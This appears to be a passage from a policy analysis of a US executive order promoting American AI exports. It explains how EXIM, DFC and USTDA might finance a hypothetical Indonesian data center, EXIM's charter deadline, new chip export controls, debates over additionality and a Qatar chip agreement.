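Section 4(c) gives the Secretary of State six tasks, in consultation with EDAG. He must develop and execute a single government strategy for exporting American AI and technical standards, align technical, financial and diplomatic resources to support the selected packages, and coordinate American participation in international AI initiatives and country partnerships. He must also help partner governments create conditions that suit American systems, and analyze the foreign rules and technical barriers that put American products at a disadvantage. Finally, he must work with the Small Business Administration to encourage investment in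 small American companies that develop AI or make the hardware for it. The order sets no deadline for any of these tasks and does not require him to publish the strategy.

### Three agencies and one data center

Section 4(d) requires EDAG's members to support the selected packages with available federal tools "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It cites the statutes behind those tools but does not name the agencies.

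| Citation | Agency | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 12 U.S.C. 635 | Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) | Direct loans and loan guarantees |
| 22 U.S.C. 9621 | US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance, credit guarantees |
| 22 U.S.C. 2421(b) | US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) | Technical assistance and feasibility studies |

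Suppose an Indonesian telecom company wants to build a $300 million data center in Surabaya, including $200 million of equipment from an American consortium. Before anyone commits to the project, USTDA could pay for a feasibility study of whether the local grid can supply enough power and whether enough customers would rent the computers.

EXIM could then guarantee a bank's $160 million loan to the telecom company for the equipment. If the company stopped paying, EXIM would cover the bank's loss, so the bank could charge less interest. EXIM could also lend the money itself.

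Investors would provide the other $140 million: $80 million from the telecom company and $30 million each from an American cloud company and DFC, which would become a part-owner. DFC could also insure the cloud company's stake against political risks such as war, expropriation or currency restrictions. It would compensate the cloud company if the Indonesian government seized the data center, but not if the data center merely had too few customers. American diplomats could press Indonesia to change a data rule that hindered the project.

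Each agency decides whether to take part. EXIM's charter lets it lend only with a "reasonable assurance of repayment", so it would have to refuse if the telecom company were close to bankruptcy, even if Commerce supported the package. The Surabaya guarantee would also need a vote of EXIM's board, because staff can approve only transactions below $25 million. The board needs three voting members for a quorum and had exactly three in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026).

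A company can get this help without designation. The Congressional Research Service reports that EXIM approved a $66 million guarantee of American exports for a data center in Côte d'Ivoire months before Commerce selected its first packages.

### What "priority" is worth

Under the International Trade Administration's April notice, a designated package goes on the public menu that American officials can show to foreign buyers. If officials consider it to be in the US interest, the package also gets "one or more" of four kinds of help: introductions and advocacy abroad, a place at Program events, priority in export-license review, and priority referral to the federal lenders.

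The notice does not guarantee a license, financing, advocacy or a buyer. It also allows Commerce to support a competitor, including one outside the Program. American officials could therefore back another company for the same contract even if the Surabaya consortium is on the menu.

Priority mostly means faster handling, so it matters more when the wait is long. For advocacy, the advantage over other exporters may be small, because Commerce already lobbies foreign buyers for American companies in every industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits the department's Advocacy Center with $383 billion in deals since January 20, 2025, more than five times the total for the same period of the Biden administration. That figure shows how widely Commerce offers this help, but not how many of the deals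 the companies would have lost without it.

### How much money there is

The order gives the three agencies no new money. IFP put the combined lending authority of EXIM and DFC at about $305 billion over six years, including $205 billion for DFC. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026.

The $305 billion probably overstates what is left to lend. It includes only the unused part of EXIM's $135 billion limit but apparently all of DFC's. Figures in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, an early analysis of the order, imply that DFC had already used about $49 billion of its previous, smaller limit.

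The agencies also lend far less each year than their limits suggest. EXIM approved $8.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, and DFC has never committed more than $12 billion in a year, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. Together, these amounts equal about 3 percent of the cloud companies' expected spending for 2026, and they also have to cover the agencies' other projects, such as railways and power plants.

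AI also faces strong competition for EXIM financing. EXIM's leadership has signaled that it could put all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals. In February 2026, its board approved a record loan of up to $10 billion for a minerals reserve. A 2019 law directs EXIM to set aside at least 20 percent of its financing authority, or $27 billion, for countering Chinese export subsidies and supporting advanced technologies, but AI shares that money with semiconductors, renewable energy and other fields.

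These sums are too small to change what Microsoft builds in Germany, but they could matter to the Surabaya telecom company if local banks charged a high interest rate. This is part of IFP's case for focusing on contested markets, where a modest guarantee or insurance policy can draw in private money. USTDA has the smallest budget of the three agencies, at $87 million for 2026. IFP cites the agency's audited figure of $231 in American exports for every dollar it spent in fiscal year 2024, though some of those exports might have happened without a study.

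### EXIM's AI initiative and its own deadline

EXIM has done the most to adapt its rules to the Program. On May 21, 2026, it launched the ExportAI Initiative, since renamed ExportSI. EXIM (2026) said the initiative would unlock "potentially billions in financing" for AI exports, but the agency did not set aside a particular sum.

The main change concerns foreign parts. EXIM uses American content as a proxy for American jobs and ordinarily lends less when more of an export comes from abroad. This is a problem for AI servers because their most valuable chips are often made in Taiwan. If half the value of the Surabaya equipment were foreign, the $160 million guarantee could shrink considerably.

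Under the initiative, EXIM counts some of an export's foreign content toward the amount it can finance if Commerce has designated the export. In EXIM's example, this adds more than $80 million, or about a third, to its support. EXIM also requires a simpler statement from the exporter instead of detailed certificates of where the parts come from, but keeps its usual standards for judging whether a borrower will repay.

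The larger guarantee is the clearest financial benefit of designation so far, assuming EXIM's "Commerce-designated" exports are the packages selected under the Program. It is also in some tension with the Program's preference for hardware with at least 51 percent American content, because it makes the foreign content easier to finance.

The initiative may have little time to use EXIM financing, because EXIM's charter, which Congress last renewed in 2019, expires on December 31, 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, EXIM can manage its existing loans and guarantees but generally cannot approve new ones. A guarantee for Surabaya still under review at that point would have to wait for Congress. The lapse would not affect DFC, which Congress renewed in 2025.

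Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, reported on December 1 that legislators had not decided whether to extend the charter of the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) or close the bank. One Senate bill would extend the charter by ten years, and another would raise the lending limit to $205 billion. CSIS's *Energy Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization* named the annual defense authorization act as a likely vehicle for renewal. EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, wanted Congress to pass at least a simple extension before debating reforms, while the White House seemed to want a more ambitious package.

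### Promotion under export controls

The order does not relax any export control, so a consortium with a designated package must still get a license wherever another exporter would. According to The Deep Dive's *EXIM Board Set to Vote Thursday on ExportAI Initiative*, the consortium must have any required license before EXIM can release any money. IAPS therefore considered faster licensing one of the most valuable things the Program could offer, and expected it to appeal most to companies selling to countries where chips need a license.

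The number of such countries grew three days after Commerce announced the 33 packages, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published its November 19 rule covering Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries. This makes priority review more useful. But the rule's exception for American-owned companies does not depend on designation. An American-owned cloud company that had never applied to the Program could use it, while the Surabaya consortium would need a license because an Indonesian company owns most of the data center.

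The America First Policy Institute had recommended nearly the reverse. It wanted BIS to identify countries with a high risk of diversion to China and require companies to export to them through the Program's consortia. BIS identified the countries but gave the easier route to American-owned companies in general. Ownership is simpler to check than a consortium's promises, but the rule gives a large cloud company less reason to join the Program.

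The rule also restricts how the chips are used after delivery. A data center anywhere in the world, even an American-owned one, needs a license to give a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, remote access to a significant volume of advanced computing power. The Surabaya operator would therefore need BIS's permission to later rent much of its capacity to a Chinese AI developer, even though its chips had arrived legally. Data centers that already had such customers on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

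The restriction fits the order's aim of reducing dependence on adversaries' AI. The America First Policy Institute describes a $2.5 billion data center in Malaysia where ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, apparently without breaking the law. If EXIM or DFC had helped pay for it, American taxpayers would have subsidized a Chinese competitor.

Export controls can also hurt the customers the Program is trying to win. In mid-2026, for example, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argued at Brookings that this undercut the administration's export policy, since it could hardly sell the full American stack while withholding the best models. The European Union's technology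 chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

Kerry was acting Secretary of Commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology. He expected a similar reaction to the cutoff, and noted that 46 countries were putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of those projects must have started before the cutoff, so the figure does not show its effect.

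Washington later lifted the restrictions, which addresses the complaint that it would not sell its best models. That does less to restore trust, and Kerry had argued that even a short embargo would do damage. An Indonesian hospital that had built its records system on Fable 5 would have learned that Washington could take away the model while leaving the data center untouched. Neither DFC's insurance for the American investor nor EXIM's guarantee for the bank would have compensated the hospital.

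### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that the Program will back deals companies would have made anyway. They want Commerce to test whether federal support changes the outcome, which economists call additionality. Companies responding to the April notice say which kinds of help they would like, but they are not asked to show that a deal would fail without it.

Under one proposal, Commerce would ask each company what specific obstacle is blocking its deal and how the Program's tools would remove it. Commerce would then check that the buyer is serious, that China might otherwise win in that country, and that the project would lead to lasting use of American technology. For the rare deals that Washington initiates, Commerce and USTDA would turn the foreign partner's needs into a written request, collect competing American bids, and let the partner choose.

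These tests would be most useful for advocacy and licensing. EXIM already has its own version. It aims to support only exports that would not otherwise take place, and it may ask for evidence of foreign competition or a lack of affordable private finance. A data center in South Korea that commercial banks were eager to fund should fail that test. Commerce has no comparable test to stop it from using its diplomats' time on the same project.

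Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that additionality has a drawback, because the deals that most need government help are also the most likely to become "white elephants with no sustainable business case". Private banks may refuse to lend to the Surabaya telecom company because they overestimate the political risk, which a guarantee can fix. But they may also refuse because few people in Surabaya would pay for the computing power, and a guarantee would not change that.

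The America First Policy Institute argued that the Program's priority licensing and advocacy are not enough to persuade large AI companies to form and fund consortia for strategic projects. It wants the president or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of EXIM's and DFC's limits, about $75 billion, for the Program. Commerce could also give participating companies shares in AI projects financed by the investments that Japan and South Korea promised in their trade agreements with the United States.

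The existing incentives seem to have been enough to attract the 78 applications, but applying costs much less than building in a difficult market. The America First Policy Institute may well be right that such projects need more money. But a $75 billion reserve would make the additionality test more important, because officials with that much to commit and few sound projects in contested countries would be tempted to finance safe projects that needed no help.

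### First results and the Qatar agreement

The Program has not yet produced much evidence for either view. As of early December 2026, less than three weeks after Commerce published its selections, no company appears to have announced a deal closed through a designated package. Large data center contracts usually take far longer than three weeks to close.

Commerce announced a chip agreement with Qatar's government on November 23, but the agreement seems to have used a separate route. Commerce will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American companies' data centers in the country. BIS will monitor the security conditions.

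In its announcement, Commerce compares the agreement to earlier government-to-government deals in the Gulf and does not mention the Program, a consortium or a full-stack package. Qatar obtained a commitment to authorize a stated number of chips, but Commerce promises consortia on its menu only priority consideration when they apply for a license.
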